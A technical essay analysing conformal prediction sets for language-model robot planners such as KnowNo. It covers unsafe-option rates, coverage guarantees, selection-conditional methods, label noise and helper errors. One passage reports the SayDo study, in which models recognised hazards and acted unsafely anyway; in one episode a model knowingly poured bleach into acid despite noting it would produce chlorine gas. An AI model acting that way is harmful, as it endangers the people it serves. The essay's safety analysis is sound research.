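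Many of the unsafe options did what the person asked, so misread instructions do not explain why they were in the sets. Liang and colleagues also count the sets that contain an option that deviates from the instruction. On the safety-critical scenarios, 28% of KnowNo's sets contained such an option, while 64% contained an unsafe one. So in at least 36% of scenarios, the set contained an unsafe option that followed the instruction. On the main test, by contrast, 51% of sets contained an option that did not fit the instruction, and only 7% contained an unsafe one. Most of the irrelevant options were harmless, like the apple offered to someone who wants a soda.

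### Why 7% becomes 64%

A set can include an unsafe option only if the model has listed one. When someone asks for a Coke and there are a Coke, a Pepsi and a bag of chips on the counter, nothing the robot might fetch is dangerous, so the set contains no unsafe option however badly the model scores them. Many of the tasks in the main test are like this. Every scenario in the safety-critical collection contains a hazard, and the instruction often fits it. KnowNo's first prompt makes the model likely to list the hazard, because it steers the model towards plans that differ in meaning. With a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the counter, the obvious way to write two different plans is to use one bowl in each.

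The overall contamination rate is therefore roughly a product:

unsafe contamination rate = w × r,

where w is the share of scenarios that offer an unsafe option and r is the share of those in which the option stays in the set. Suppose r is 64%, as in the safety-critical collection. Then the 7.0% on the main test corresponds to a w of about 11%. This is only a rough calculation, since the hazards in the two tests may not be equally hard to spot. It still shows how much the result depends on the kitchen. The same planner would have a contamination rate of 1.3% in a kitchen where 2% of requests involve a hazard, and 32% in one where half of them do.

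This makes 7.0% a poor number to quote on its own. A manufacturer could lower it by adding more requests for drinks to the test, without improving the robot. The 64% better reflects how the planner behaves when a dangerous option is available, which is what a buyer needs to know. But it doesn't predict how often the planner would choose a dangerous option in a home, because no home presents only hazardous situations.

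Liang and colleagues also tested Prompt Set, which skips conformal prediction and asks the model to list the plausible options. On the safety-critical scenarios with GPT-4 Turbo, 31% of its sets contained an unsafe option, about half of KnowNo's figure, but only 55% contained the correct plan. KnowNo's sets were larger and, as one would expect, contained both the correct plan and unsafe options far more often. Covering the correct plan less often does not always mean including fewer unsafe options, though. When the researchers asked the model to explain its reasoning before listing the options, only 47% of sets contained the correct plan and 54% contained an unsafe option.

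### Tests on newer models

Published contamination rates for more recent models seem to be lacking, but two later studies bear on whether the problem is likely to persist.

Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods on a new set of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks, each paired with an unambiguous version. Safety was the issue in 15.5% of the pairs, for instance when the robot must work out which plates can go in a microwave. They ran the methods with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models from Meta, using 100 examples for calibration and 800 for testing. On tasks where the answer was a matter of preference, they measured how well the prediction sets matched the options a person would hesitate between. The score, the number of options in both sets divided by the number in either, was below 20% for every method. They did not count unsafe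 options.

The sets in this study usually contained only one option, because the models, especially the GPT models, scored one option far above the rest. Yet when Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, the robot asked for help 80% of the time, much as Ren and colleagues had found. The kind of failure can therefore depend on the tasks and on how a model spreads its scores. A model that spreads its scores puts both the metal bowl and the plastic one in the set, whereas a very confident model leaves only one bowl, which the robot uses without asking.

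The other study, *SayDo* (2026), tested what frontier models do when they recognise a hazard, both in single exchanges and in continuous control of a simulated robot. It did not use conformal prediction. The model had pointed out the hazard beforehand in 90% of the single exchanges that ended in an unsafe action, and in 55% of the robot-control episodes that did. These percentages cover only unsafe episodes, so they do not measure how often the models acted unsafely. *SayDo* notes that part of the gap between the two settings may come from how much of the model's output the classifier could see.

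Where the model's reasoning was visible, the instruction was often the stated reason for going ahead. In one simulated episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would produce chlorine gas, chose to pour it anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its final report.

This matters for prediction sets because KnowNo's second prompt tells the model to pick the correct option. A model that can identify metal as dangerous in a microwave may still score the metal bowl above the cut-off as "correct" when the instruction calls for it. Better information about hazards should help with the plastic tray, since the older models may have lacked the information that it melts. *SayDo* gives some reason to doubt that this will be enough when the user's wording favours the hazardous option.

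### "The person will reject it"

When the set contains several plans, the robot stops and asks a person to choose. An unsafe option therefore does harm only if the person picks it, and one can argue that any sensible person who sees "metal bowl" will choose something else.

Asking more often did prevent unsafe actions that the robot would otherwise have taken on its own. On the main test with GPT-4 Turbo, 7.0% of KnowNo's sets contained an unsafe option, but its unsafe rate was 1.0%. In 12 of the 14 cases with an unsafe option, then, the robot would have asked a person before acting. Prompt Set had half as many sets with an unsafe option, at 3.5%, but its unsafe rate was 2.5%. The contrast was larger with GPT-3.5. About 12% of sets contained an unsafe option under either method, but the unsafe rate was 0.5% for KnowNo and 5.5% for Prompt Set. Asking a person, even when the set contains an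 unsafe option, is clearly better than heating the metal bowl without asking.

The second half of the reply depends on Ren and colleagues' assumption that the helper answers faithfully. Under that assumption the unsafe option is harmless, but only because the helper rejects it. A helper who always rejects dangerous plans would keep the kitchen just as safe if the robot skipped calibration and listed all five options every time. With such a helper, conformal prediction usefully spares the person some reading and some interruptions, but it doesn't make the answers any safer.

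With a less than perfect helper, the share of scenarios in which a question leads to an unsafe action is

q × p,

where q is the share of scenarios in which the robot's question includes an unsafe option and p is the chance that the helper then picks it. The coverage guarantee limits neither. On the main test, q was 6.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. On the safety-critical scenarios it was at least 42%, because 64% of the sets contained an unsafe option and the robot went without asking in only 22% of cases. More than half of the robot's questions there offered the person something dangerous.

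Suppose p is 1%, though how often real helpers choose badly is a separate question. A robot that receives 20 instructions a day, with the main test's mix of scenarios, would then take an unsafe action chosen by a helper about once every 12 weeks. If every scenario were safety-critical, it would do so at least once every 12 days.

KnowNo turns the prediction set into an ordinary question for the helper, using either simple rules or a language model. For the three bowls, this might be "Would you like the ceramic, plastic or metal bowl?" The scores are the model's estimates of how likely each option is to be correct, so the software has no separate estimate of danger to include. A helper who can't see the counter, or who doesn't know that one of the bowls has a metal rim, gets no warning from the question.

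The reply is weakest when the helper made the dangerous request. Someone who has just said "put the metal bowl in the microwave" is unlikely to reject the metal bowl when the robot offers it as an option.

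## A set with one option can still be wrong

If the robot asks a person about the metal bowl, that person can at least say no, but when the set has only one option, the robot carries out the plan before anyone sees it.

Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and means the plastic one. In this example, with invented numbers, the model scores the metal bowl 0.85, the plastic bowl 0.08 and the other three options a combined 0.07. The set includes only options that score at least 0.20. That leaves only the metal bowl, so the robot microwaves it.

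A single-option set means only that one score passed the cut-off and four did not, so the robot isn't necessarily certain. The passing score need not be high. If the cut-off is 0.40, the metal bowl scores 0.41 and the plastic bowl 0.39, the robot chooses the metal bowl by a margin of 0.02. If four options each score below a cut-off c, the fifth must score above 1 − 4c, which is 0.60 when c is 0.10 but only 0.20 when c is 0.20.

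Calibration does protect against a model that is confidently wrong most of the time. Wang and colleagues started from a small language model that gave a high score to a wrong action on every validation problem. Calibration set the cut-off so low that all six available actions passed at every step, so the robot never acted without help.

Calibration does not detect a model that is confidently wrong only occasionally. When q̂ is the 341st smallest of 400 values of κ, it does not depend on how much larger the remaining 59 are. If q̂ is 0.80, the cut-off would be the same whether the model scored the correct plan 0.19 or 0.001 in all 59 of those scenarios.

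### How many unsupervised actions can be wrong

Call a single-option set wrong if its one plan is not the labelled plan. Every such set misses the labelled plan, so

P(one option, and it is wrong) ≤ P(the set misses the labelled plan) ≤ ε.

Dividing by the probability of a single-option set gives

P(wrong given one option) ≤ ε / P(one option).

With ε = 15%, the limit depends heavily on how often the robot acts alone:

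| Share of cases in which the robot acts alone | Largest share of those actions that can be wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 37% | 41% |
| 22.5% | 67% |
| 15% or less | 100% |

The 22.5% and 37% come from Liang and colleagues' main test with GPT-4 Turbo, where KnowNo asked for help in 77.5% of cases and their own planner, combined with conformal prediction, asked in 63%. They count a request for help only when the set has more than one option, so any empty sets would make the true shares of one-option sets smaller and the limits weaker.

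In 1,000 instructions, KnowNo would act alone about 225 times. The 85% coverage guarantee allows 150 sets that omit the correct plan, and all 150 could fall among those 225 actions, leaving about 75 correct ones.

This worst case is less contrived than it looks. A set of all five options never misses, because one of them is a catch-all, so misses can happen only in smaller sets. But easy scenes, which the model usually gets right, tend to produce single-option sets. The coverage guarantee does not determine which effect is stronger.

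Oddly, asking for help more often weakens the guarantee for the actions a robot takes without asking. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo asked in 94% of cases, and the theorem would still hold if all of the other 12 actions in 200 were wrong. The total number of unsupervised mistakes stays within 15 per 100 instructions, which matters to someone counting accidents per month. But a person watching the robot carry a bowl towards the microwave without having asked will care how often the actions it takes without asking are wrong.

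A user could try to fix this by choosing a smaller ε. To keep errors to 5% of unsupervised actions when the robot acts alone in 22.5% of cases, ε would have to be about 1.1%. But a smaller ε usually makes the robot act alone less often, so ε then has to be smaller still.

### What KnowNo did when it acted alone

Liang and colleagues report an *overstep rate* of 35.3% for KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on the main test. This is how often the robot is wrong or overconfident when it is certain. The rate is about half the theoretical limit of 67%, but the two numbers measure different things.

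In one of their examples, a person says "bring me the sponge" when there is a clean sponge and a dirty one on the counter. KnowNo's set contains only the clean sponge. If the person wanted the clean one, the set covers the intended plan, so this does not count as an error under the limit above. But both sponges fit the instruction, so the robot was arguably overconfident in not asking. The definitions of the measures do not specify how to count such a case or an empty set.

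"Certain" seems to mean something other than "did not ask", at least in this test. KnowNo did not ask in 45 of the 200 cases, and no whole number of cases out of 45 gives 35.3% (15 would be 33.3% and 16 would be 35.6%). On the original kitchen tasks, without the added hazards, the figures do fit that meaning. The overstep rate was 37.5% with GPT-4 (21 of 56 cases) and 58.8% with GPT-3.5 (30 of 51). The GPT-3.5 rate happens to equal the limit of 0.15/0.255, though some of those 30 cases may be like the sponge.

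Counting how often the prediction set leaves out the intended plan gives a cleaner check. On 200 unambiguous instructions, KnowNo with GPT-4 left out the intended plan 10 times and acted without asking 127 times, so at most 8% of those 127 actions could be errors. On 200 ambiguous instructions, it left out the intended plan 13 times and acted without asking 29 times. In at least 16 of those 29 cases, the robot chose what the person wanted even though the instruction was unclear. Whether those cases count as mistakes depends on whether the robot should have asked even though it guessed correctly.

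KnowNo's unsafe rate with GPT-4 Turbo is 1.0%, much lower than its overstep rate, partly because it is a share of all cases. KnowNo took 2 unsafe actions in 200 scenarios, or in about 4% of the 45 cases where it did not ask. With GPT-3.5 the rate is 0.5%, or 1 unsafe action, but KnowNo acted only 12 times. These counts are far too small to rank the models. For GPT-4 Turbo, 2 in 200 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

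Most of the oversteps were evidently harmless, as expected on a test with so many requests for drinks and snacks. If roughly 11% of the scenarios offered a dangerous option, as the contamination rates suggest, an overall unsafe rate of 1.0% means a rate of about 9% in those scenarios. Liang and colleagues do not report an unsafe rate for the safety-critical collection, where it would be most useful. KnowNo acted without asking in 22% of the scenarios in that collection, so the unsafe rate there could be as high as 22%.

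At 20 instructions a day with the main test's mix, a rate of 1.0% means the robot would take an unsafe action on its own about every five days, which is a lot for a kitchen. When a question included an unsafe option, helpers would have to choose it about one time in six for the questions to cause as much harm as the single-option sets.

### A guarantee for the cases in which the robot acts alone

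Other fields have the same problem. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, describe a proposal in medical diagnosis to refer a case to a person when its prediction set is large, which implicitly approves the small sets. They also cite a drug-screening dataset in which more than 30% of the sets containing only the label "active" were wrong, although the target error rate was 1%. These were the sets a chemist would have wanted to act on. If overall coverage held, the limit above implies that they made up at most about 3% of cases.

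The ordinary guarantee fails here because of selection. A new scene is exchangeable with the calibration scenes, but a new scene *that produced a single-option set* is not exchangeable with all of them. Jin and Ren aim instead for *selection-conditional coverage*:

P(the set contains the labelled answer, given that the case was selected) ≥ 1 − ε.

Their method, JOMI, can use almost any selection rule, including "the first set has one option". Applied to a robot, it would work like this:

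1. The software builds the usual prediction set. If several options remain, the robot asks.
2. If one remains, the software looks for calibration scenarios that would also have been selected in the new scene's place. It tests each one by swapping it with the new scene and rerunning the selection.
3. From these scenarios alone, the *reference set*, it computes a new cut-off and builds a second prediction set for the new scene.

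The swapping takes little computation because replacing one of the 400 calibration values moves the original cut-off by at most one place in the ranking, and the software has only five possible answers to try as the label of the new scene.

If KnowNo gives single-option sets in 22.5% of cases, about 90 of the 400 calibration scenarios are in the reference set. For 85% coverage, the new cut-off comes from the 78th smallest value of κ among those 90. If the single option was right in 80 of them, the 78th value belongs to a scenario the model got right, so the new cut-off is no lower than the old one and adds no options to the set.

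Now suppose the single option was right in only 60 scenarios. The 78th value then belongs to a scenario in which the correct plan scored below 0.20, say 0.05. With a cut-off of 0.05, the plastic bowl at 0.08 joins the metal bowl in the set, and the robot asks a person to choose. The question still offers an unsafe option, but the person sees the plan before the robot acts.

The new guarantee applies to the second set, not the robot's action. If the robot acts whenever the second set has one option, it is selecting cases again, so the error bound must again be divided by the fraction of cases selected. Suppose 90% of the scenes with one option in the first set also have one in the second. Then at most 0.15/0.90, or about 17%, of the resulting actions can be wrong. This is far below 67% but slightly above the 15% a user might expect.

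For a 99% guarantee, JOMI also needs at least 99 single-option scenarios in its reference set, because with fewer the formula keeps every option. At the rate KnowNo produced single-option sets with GPT-4 Turbo, collecting 99 takes about 440 calibration scenarios. With GPT-3.5, which produced them in at most 6% of cases, it takes at least about 1,650. The method still assumes that scenarios are exchangeable and labels are trustworthy. Its guarantee is also an average over everything the robot does alone, so correct choices of drinks can offset wrong choices of bowls.

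Jin and Ren tested JOMI on drug discovery and health-risk prediction. Ordinary prediction sets covered the selected cases too often in some tests and too rarely in others, while JOMI reached its target in all of them. These results support the method, but they don't show how many extra questions a robot would have to ask if it used JOMI.

### Choosing which plans to trust

Another approach is to test whether the model's top-ranked plan is good enough to carry out, without building a prediction set. Jin and Ren describe *conformal selection*, a method Jin and Candès developed to pick promising cases, such as drug candidates that bind strongly to a target, while limiting the share of bad picks.

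An engineer could adapt it to a robot by labelling each calibration scenario according to whether the top-ranked plan was acceptable. Each new instruction then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scenarios whose top plan was unacceptable but scored at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small p means few of the model's past mistakes scored this high. If 11 of the 400 calibration scenarios had an unacceptable top plan scoring 0.85 or more, p for the metal bowl, which scored 0.85, would be 12/401, or about 3%.

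For a batch of m instructions, the software uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which plans the robot carries out. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the tolerated share of unacceptable plans. The robot carries out the k plans with the smallest p-values and asks about the rest. This keeps the expected share of unacceptable plans among those carried out at or below q. With 100 instructions and q = 5%, carrying out 20 plans requires the 20th smallest p-value to be at most 1%, so at most three calibration mistakes can have scored as high as the 20th plan.

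This controls the quantity a robot's owner would want to know, but only for batches. With a single instruction the rule becomes "act if p ≤ q", and the guarantee becomes

P(the robot acts, and the plan is unacceptable) ≤ q.

That is the same kind of guarantee ordinary coverage already gives for single-option sets, and dividing by the probability of acting weakens it in the same way. The batch version could help a warehouse robot with a list of jobs for the night, but not a kitchen robot that has to respond to each request as it comes, at least not directly.

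Jin and Ren similarly note that, for one new case at a time, any ordinary conformal set already controls the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of selected cases whose sets miss the right answer.

### Training a model to leave fewer options

Training a model to produce more single-option sets should help, because a larger share of them lowers the limit ε / P(one option). But people also see fewer of the robot's plans. CoFineLLM, a training method from Wang and colleagues, shows both effects.

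CoFineLLM minimises the sum of two terms. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards a high score for the correct action. The other term is a small constant λ times a penalty that, for each training example, is roughly

max(0, score of the strongest wrong action − cut-off), if the correct action is in the set, and 0 otherwise.

Training uses a smooth version of this penalty and recomputes the cut-off periodically as the model changes. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the correct choice is the plastic bowl, scores of 0.46 for plastic and 0.33 for metal give a penalty of 0.13. If the metal bowl scores 0.85 and the plastic one 0.08, the penalty is zero, because the correct plan is not in the set. Only the cross-entropy term then pushes the model away from the confident mistake. Wang and colleagues designed the loss this way so that the model learns to be right before it learns to be decisive.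 With an earlier loss that also penalised large sets lacking the correct action, their model learned nothing and kept asking at every step.

They trained Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, on 4,000 missions, such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key", in a simulated grid world. The robot can turn left or right, go forward, and pick up, drop or toggle an object. They tested it on 400 further missions, and on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The comparison model was trained the same way but without the set-size penalty. The last column shows the share of failed missions divided by the share completed without a question.

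| Test and target coverage | Training | Steps with a question | Missions with no question | Correct missions | Most that can be wrong among missions with no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid, 95% | comparison | 12.7% | 41.2% | 98.7% | 3.2% |
| Original grid, 95% | CoFineLLM | 9.7% | 49.8% | 98.7% | 2.6% |
| Original grid, 85% | comparison | 3.7% | 76.3% | 96.1% | 5.1% |
| Original grid, 85% | CoFineLLM | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97.0% | 3.3% |
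| New grid, 95% | comparison | 11.7% | 58.9% | 95.1% | 8.3% |
| New grid, 95% | CoFineLLM | 6.0% | 71.7% | 98.1% | 2.6% |

Sets can shrink because a model has become more accurate or only because it has become more confident. Here accuracy held up or improved while the robot asked fewer questions, which is good evidence against overconfidence. The limits in the last column are also much lower than the guarantee alone would give. For CoFineLLM on the original grid at 95%, the guarantee alone would give a limit of 5/49.8, or about 10%.

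Wang and colleagues do not report how often a single-option set contained the wrong action. The last column gives an upper limit on errors only for whole missions that the robot completed without help. It excludes single-option steps in missions where the robot asked for help at another step. Those missions were about half the total on the original grid at 95%.

None of the errors in these tests was dangerous, since a wrong move in the grid world means turning left instead of right or dropping a ball in the wrong square. Training on kitchen tasks could produce equally small sets and equally good averages even if the model still assigns high confidence to the metal bowl. Detecting that would require counting the single-option sets in hazardous scenes and reporting how many contained an unsafe plan.

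## Errors by the people who label the data and answer the robot

The guarantees so far define a correct plan as one that an annotator marked correct, and KnowNo's completion guarantee also assumes that the helper answers every question correctly. Annotators and helpers both make mistakes. The threshold is calculated using the annotators' labels, so a labeling mistake can affect every later scene, while a helper's mistake affects one task.

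### How Ren and colleagues made their labels

Ren and colleagues generated the goals for their tests instead of asking 400 people what they wanted. For the tabletop tests, software randomly picked a goal, such as putting two blocks in the blue bowl, and then an unclear wording for it, such as "a couple of blocks". For the kitchen tests, software started with the instruction and randomly picked one of its possible meanings, so "Put the Coke in the drawer" was equally likely to mean the top drawer or the bottom one. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates. The researchers invented a person who likes healthy food such as eggs and dislikes donuts and Skittles, and told the language model only some of these preferences.

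An annotator then found the lettered option that matched the goal, taking about 13.5 seconds per single-step example and 36 seconds per multi-step task. An annotator working at that speed can find the option that mentions the top drawer but has little time to consider what a plate is made of.

Annotators should rarely mistake the intent under this procedure, because the goal is written down, but they can more easily miss a hazard. Suppose the goal is to warm food on the ceramic plate, whose gold rim will spark in a microwave. An annotator who reads only "ceramic plate" will mark the plan that uses it, so the label will record the intent correctly even though the plan is dangerous.

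Liang and colleagues ask more of their annotators, who must mark every option that is both safe and compliant in the worked examples that the planner consults. A language model then writes an explanation of why the marked options are valid. This helps if the annotator knows which materials melt. If the annotator wrongly marks the plastic tray as safe, the model will probably write a plausible justification, and the robot may later use it as a guide.

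Ren and colleagues imagine a robot in a real home collecting its calibration data from its owner, who states their true intentions along the way. The owner knows best which drawer they meant, but may know no more than anyone else about which trays can go in an oven.

### What wrong labels do to coverage

Let η be the share of scenes in which the annotator's label differs from the true plan, meaning the one a careful and well-informed annotator would have marked. Imagine that the same annotator also labelled every new scene, with the same tendency to err. Those labels would be exchangeable with the calibration labels, so the ordinary guarantee would apply to them:

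P(annotator's label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the set misses the true plan, then either it also misses the annotator's label or the label and the true plan differ. The first happens in at most a share ε of cases and the second in a share η, so

P(true plan is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε − η.

With ε = 0.15 and η = 0.05, the guarantee drops from 85% to 80%. In 1,000 instructions, the set may miss the true plan 200 times instead of 150.

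Whether coverage falls that far depends on which scenes the annotator mislabels. With 400 calibration scenes, the cut-off is the 341st smallest value of κ, and a 5% error rate means 20 wrong labels. The table shows roughly how these 20 errors move the cut-off within the list of κ values that perfect labels would have given.

| The 20 wrong labels | Cut-off on the correctly labelled list | Coverage of the true plan |
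|---|---|---|
| There are none | 341st | 85% |
| Random slips, onto options the model scores near zero | about 359th | about 89.5% |
| Options the model scores highly, in scenes where it scores the true plan below the cut-off | 321st | about 80% |

A random labelling slip, such as typing D instead of B, usually selects an option that the model scored low. This gives a large κ, which shifts the cut-off towards larger prediction sets. The robot then asks for help more often, and its sets contain the true plan more often than required.

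The last row describes mistakes that the annotator and the model share. Suppose the model scores the plastic tray 0.70 and the metal one 0.15, and the annotator also chooses the plastic tray, not knowing that it melts. This wrong label gives κ = 0.30, as if the model had done well, when the correct label would have given κ = 0.85, a sign that the model is bad at such scenes. Twenty labels like this make the threshold stricter, so the robot asks less often.

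Suppose that 40 of the 400 scenes involve a hazard and that all 20 errors fall among them. The overall bound is still 80%, but the annotator has marked a dangerous plan as correct in half of the hazardous scenes. If new instructions follow the same pattern, 100 in every 1,000 will involve a hazard, and in 50 of those, a prediction set will count as covering the correct plan if it contains the dangerous one. Further testing won't reveal this if the same annotator labels the test scenes, because the robot will be marked correct when it carries out the dangerous plan.

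### Experiments with noisy labels

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) report the most reassuring results, in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*. They used 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people, and treated the majority vote as the truth. They calibrated on a single annotator's labels, which differed from the majority in about 5% of images. With a target of 90%, the sets grew and coverage of the majority label rose to about 93%, as happens when labelling errors are random. If every wrong label had fallen outside the set, the expected coverage would have been 0.90/0.95, or about 95%.

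Einbinder and colleagues also tested several kinds of label error on artificial data with ten classes, again with 5% wrong labels and a 90% target. When the errors were uniformly random, coverage rose to around 94% for a classifier that knew the true probabilities. Errors that followed the classifier's own confusions had a similar effect. Coverage fell when the errors relabeled the rarest class as the most common one. They say such errors are not unusual in medicine, where few cases are abnormal and an annotator is likely to mark an abnormal one as normal.

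Kitchen hazards resemble the medical case. Most instructions are harmless, so "an option not listed here", the right label when someone asks for a metal bowl in the microwave, is the rare class. An annotator who has just labelled 50 requests for drinks and snacks is used to marking whichever option matches the words. The drop in coverage also tended to be larger with KnowNo's score than with an alternative that adds up the probabilities of all the higher-ranked options.

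Einbinder and colleagues conclude that users should feel safe using conformal prediction with noisy labels, unless the noise is adversarial or otherwise pathological. That seems fair for typing errors, but it is too optimistic for a robot whose annotators and language model may have learned about ovens from the same sort of text, and so may make the same mistakes. Their own theory allows for this, since they prove that for any pattern of label errors there is a scoring function with which the errors reduce coverage.

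An engineer who knows η can compensate by calibrating for higher coverage. If 5% of the labels are wrong, calibrating at ε = 10% is enough to guarantee 85% coverage of the true plan, and it moves the cut-off from the 341st to the 361st smallest score. Einbinder and colleagues discuss a similar correction, based on a measure of distance between the true and noisy labels, but doubt that it is very useful because the distance is hard to estimate. The correction also restores only average coverage, and if half of the hazardous scenes have the wrong label, it leaves those labels wrong.

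Much of the later work addresses the opposite problem, sets that are larger than necessary. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) says that standard sets are often too conservative when labels are randomly contaminated, and develops methods that adapt to the contamination. *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise* (2024) estimates the score each calibration example would have had with a clean label. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a modified loss function to remove the coverage gap that noise causes in systems that adjust their threshold after every case.

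The last two methods assume uniform noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the options. They also need the noise rate, which the 2024 method can estimate from the data. An annotator who marks the plastic tray is not picking at random, so applying such a correction to a robot could do harm. Shared mistakes would already have made the prediction sets too small, and the correction would shrink them further to offset random errors that never happened.

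A less elegant remedy is to have someone who knows about kitchen hazards relabel the hazardous scenes. If a tenth of the scenes are hazardous, a random sample of 100 would include only about 10 of them. Rechecking all 40 hazardous scenes takes less than half the work of rechecking that sample and would find all 20 errors in the example above, if the engineer can tell which scenes are hazardous.

### When annotators disagree

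Sensible annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose ten people read "warm this up in a bowl", and six would use the ceramic bowl and four the plastic one, both of which are safe. A majority vote, the usual practice, records "ceramic" and discards the split. If the model also favours ceramic, the prediction set may contain only the ceramic bowl. The set then always contains the voted label, even though four in ten users wanted the plastic bowl.

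Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues measured this effect in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), using dermatologists' diagnoses of skin conditions. They calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, but coverage of the dermatologists' actual opinions fell short by 10% on average.

Their alternative, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, keeps the split:

1. For each calibration scene, the software turns the annotators' answers into shares, here 0.6 for ceramic and 0.4 for plastic.
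2. It draws m labels at random according to those shares.
3. It computes the threshold from the scores of all the drawn labels together.

Drawing one label per scene keeps the usual guarantee of 1 − ε, but coverage depends considerably on which labels are drawn. Drawing several labels per scene reduces this variation, but the copies of one scene are no longer exchangeable with a new scene, so the provable guarantee weakens to 1 − 2ε, or 70% when ε is 15%. In the experiments, coverage still stayed close to 1 − ε. Stutz and colleagues also give a version whose provable coverage is very close to 1 − ε, but it requires setting aside part of the calibration data. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains the full 1 − ε with several labels per scene by replacing p-values with e-values, which are non-negative scores that average at most 1 when the label being tested is the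 right one.

All these guarantees concern what annotators would say. That is appropriate when the question is which bowl people prefer, because the answer depends only on their preferences, but it is less appropriate for hazards. If two annotators in ten notice the gold rim on a plate, a majority vote ignores them and Monte Carlo conformal prediction gives their answer a weight of one fifth, yet the plate will still spark in a microwave. The robot should ask the user when annotators disagree about a preference, but someone should inspect the object itself when they disagree about a danger.

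### When the helper gives a wrong answer

If the helper can make mistakes, a task can fail in two ways. The set may miss the correct plan, which happens in at most a share ε of cases. Or the set contains it, the robot asks, and the helper answers wrongly. Adding the two gives

P(failure) ≤ ε + P(robot asks) × P(wrong answer, given a question).

KnowNo asked for help in 77.5% of cases on Liang and colleagues' main test with GPT-4 Turbo. If helpers answer 5% of questions wrongly, they add 0.775 × 0.05, or about 3.9%, to the limit on failures, which rises from 15% to 18.9%. Per 1,000 instructions, the robot asks 775 questions and gets about 39 wrong answers, in addition to up to 150 prediction sets that miss the correct plan. If 5% of the labels are also wrong, the limit rises to 23.9%, and the minimum completion rate falls from 85% to about 76%.

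The user can lower ε to compensate, but only partly, because a smaller ε means more questions, and a robot that always asks will fail at least as often as its helper errs. If the helper is wrong 5% of the time, ε = 10% is enough to restore the 85% guarantee however often the robot asks, but no ε gives a 99% guarantee.

Longer tasks give the helper more chances to make a mistake. In Ren and colleagues' food-sorting test, which had a target success rate of 75%, the robot asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. If sorting three items takes three steps, that is about 1.7 questions per task. If the helper had a 5% chance of answering each question wrongly, the limit on the failure rate would rise by up to 8.7 percentage points.

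The bound treats all wrong answers alike, except that it ignores those given when the set lacks the correct plan. In that case the task already counts as a failure under the guarantee, so whether the helper halts the robot does not affect the bound, though it matters greatly for safety. Suppose the person wanted the plastic bowl, and the robot offers a choice between the metal bowl in the microwave and the ceramic bowl in the sink. A hurried helper may pick the metal bowl because it is closer to the request.

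### Experiments on people who choose from a set

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial to measure how often people answer wrongly and whether prediction sets help them. Each participant, recruited online, either named common objects photographed from awkward angles (20 possible answers), identified the emotion in a Reddit comment (10) or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence (10). Some had no help, some saw the model's three top-ranked answers, and some saw a conformal set.

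The researchers calibrated the conformal sets to contain the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did, so that any difference would come from the sets' varying size.

| Task | Right answer in the top three | Right answer in the conformal set | Average size of the conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

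People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks, by statistically significant margins. People using conformal sets were not always faster than people without help. The accuracy result counts in favour of KnowNo's way of asking, since people seem to benefit from a list that is short when the model is confident and longer when it isn't.

The participants had more help than a person answering a kitchen robot may have, though. They practised on 20 examples, looked at the photograph or text themselves, knew how often the sets were right and saw the correct answer after each decision. A person who answers a robot from the next room may get only the question "the ceramic, plastic or metal bowl?", and may learn of a mistake only after the robot has acted on it.

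*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports a larger study, in which 2,751 people made 194,407 predictions about natural images. In the strict version of the system, participants had to choose from the prediction set. In the lenient version, the system encouraged them to do so but let them give any other answer. Participants did better with the strict version.

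*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. The number of times participants found the right answer when the set lacked it was consistently smaller than the number of times they answered wrongly when the set contained it. Participants were not good enough at telling when the set had failed.

KnowNo relies on the helper to halt the robot when the correct plan is missing from the set, but rejecting a set at the right moment seems to be harder than choosing from a good one. Requiring the person to choose from the set also has a drawback, since they are certain to be wrong when it doesn't contain the right answer.

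A robot should let the helper say "none of these", even if this lowers accuracy, because some errors do more harm than others. The image study counted every error equally. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 questions this freedom lets the helper correct 20 bad sets but also leads the helper to wrongly reject 40 good ones. The helper then gives 20 fewer correct answers. But if a correction prevents a fire and a wrong rejection leaves the soup cold for another minute, the freedom is well worth having. The helper should always be able to stop the robot's action, even if choosing a different one takes an extra step.

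Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also assume, and report confirming in their data, that people are at least as likely to find the right answer in a smaller set as in a larger one, if both contain it. Unnecessary options can therefore raise the rate of wrong answers. A smaller ε enlarges the sets, so the robot asks more questions and people may answer each one less accurately.

### "The person knows more than the model"

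A natural reply is that the helper knows things the robot doesn't. The helper can see that the plate has a gold rim, remembers that the blue tray warped last time, and knows which soda they want. On this view, a prediction set only needs to prompt the right conversation between the robot and the helper.

When the robot asks about a preference and the helper is the person who gave the instruction, their answer settles what they meant, unless they misspeak or mishear the question. KnowNo was mainly designed for this kind of ambiguity, and asking is the right way to resolve it.

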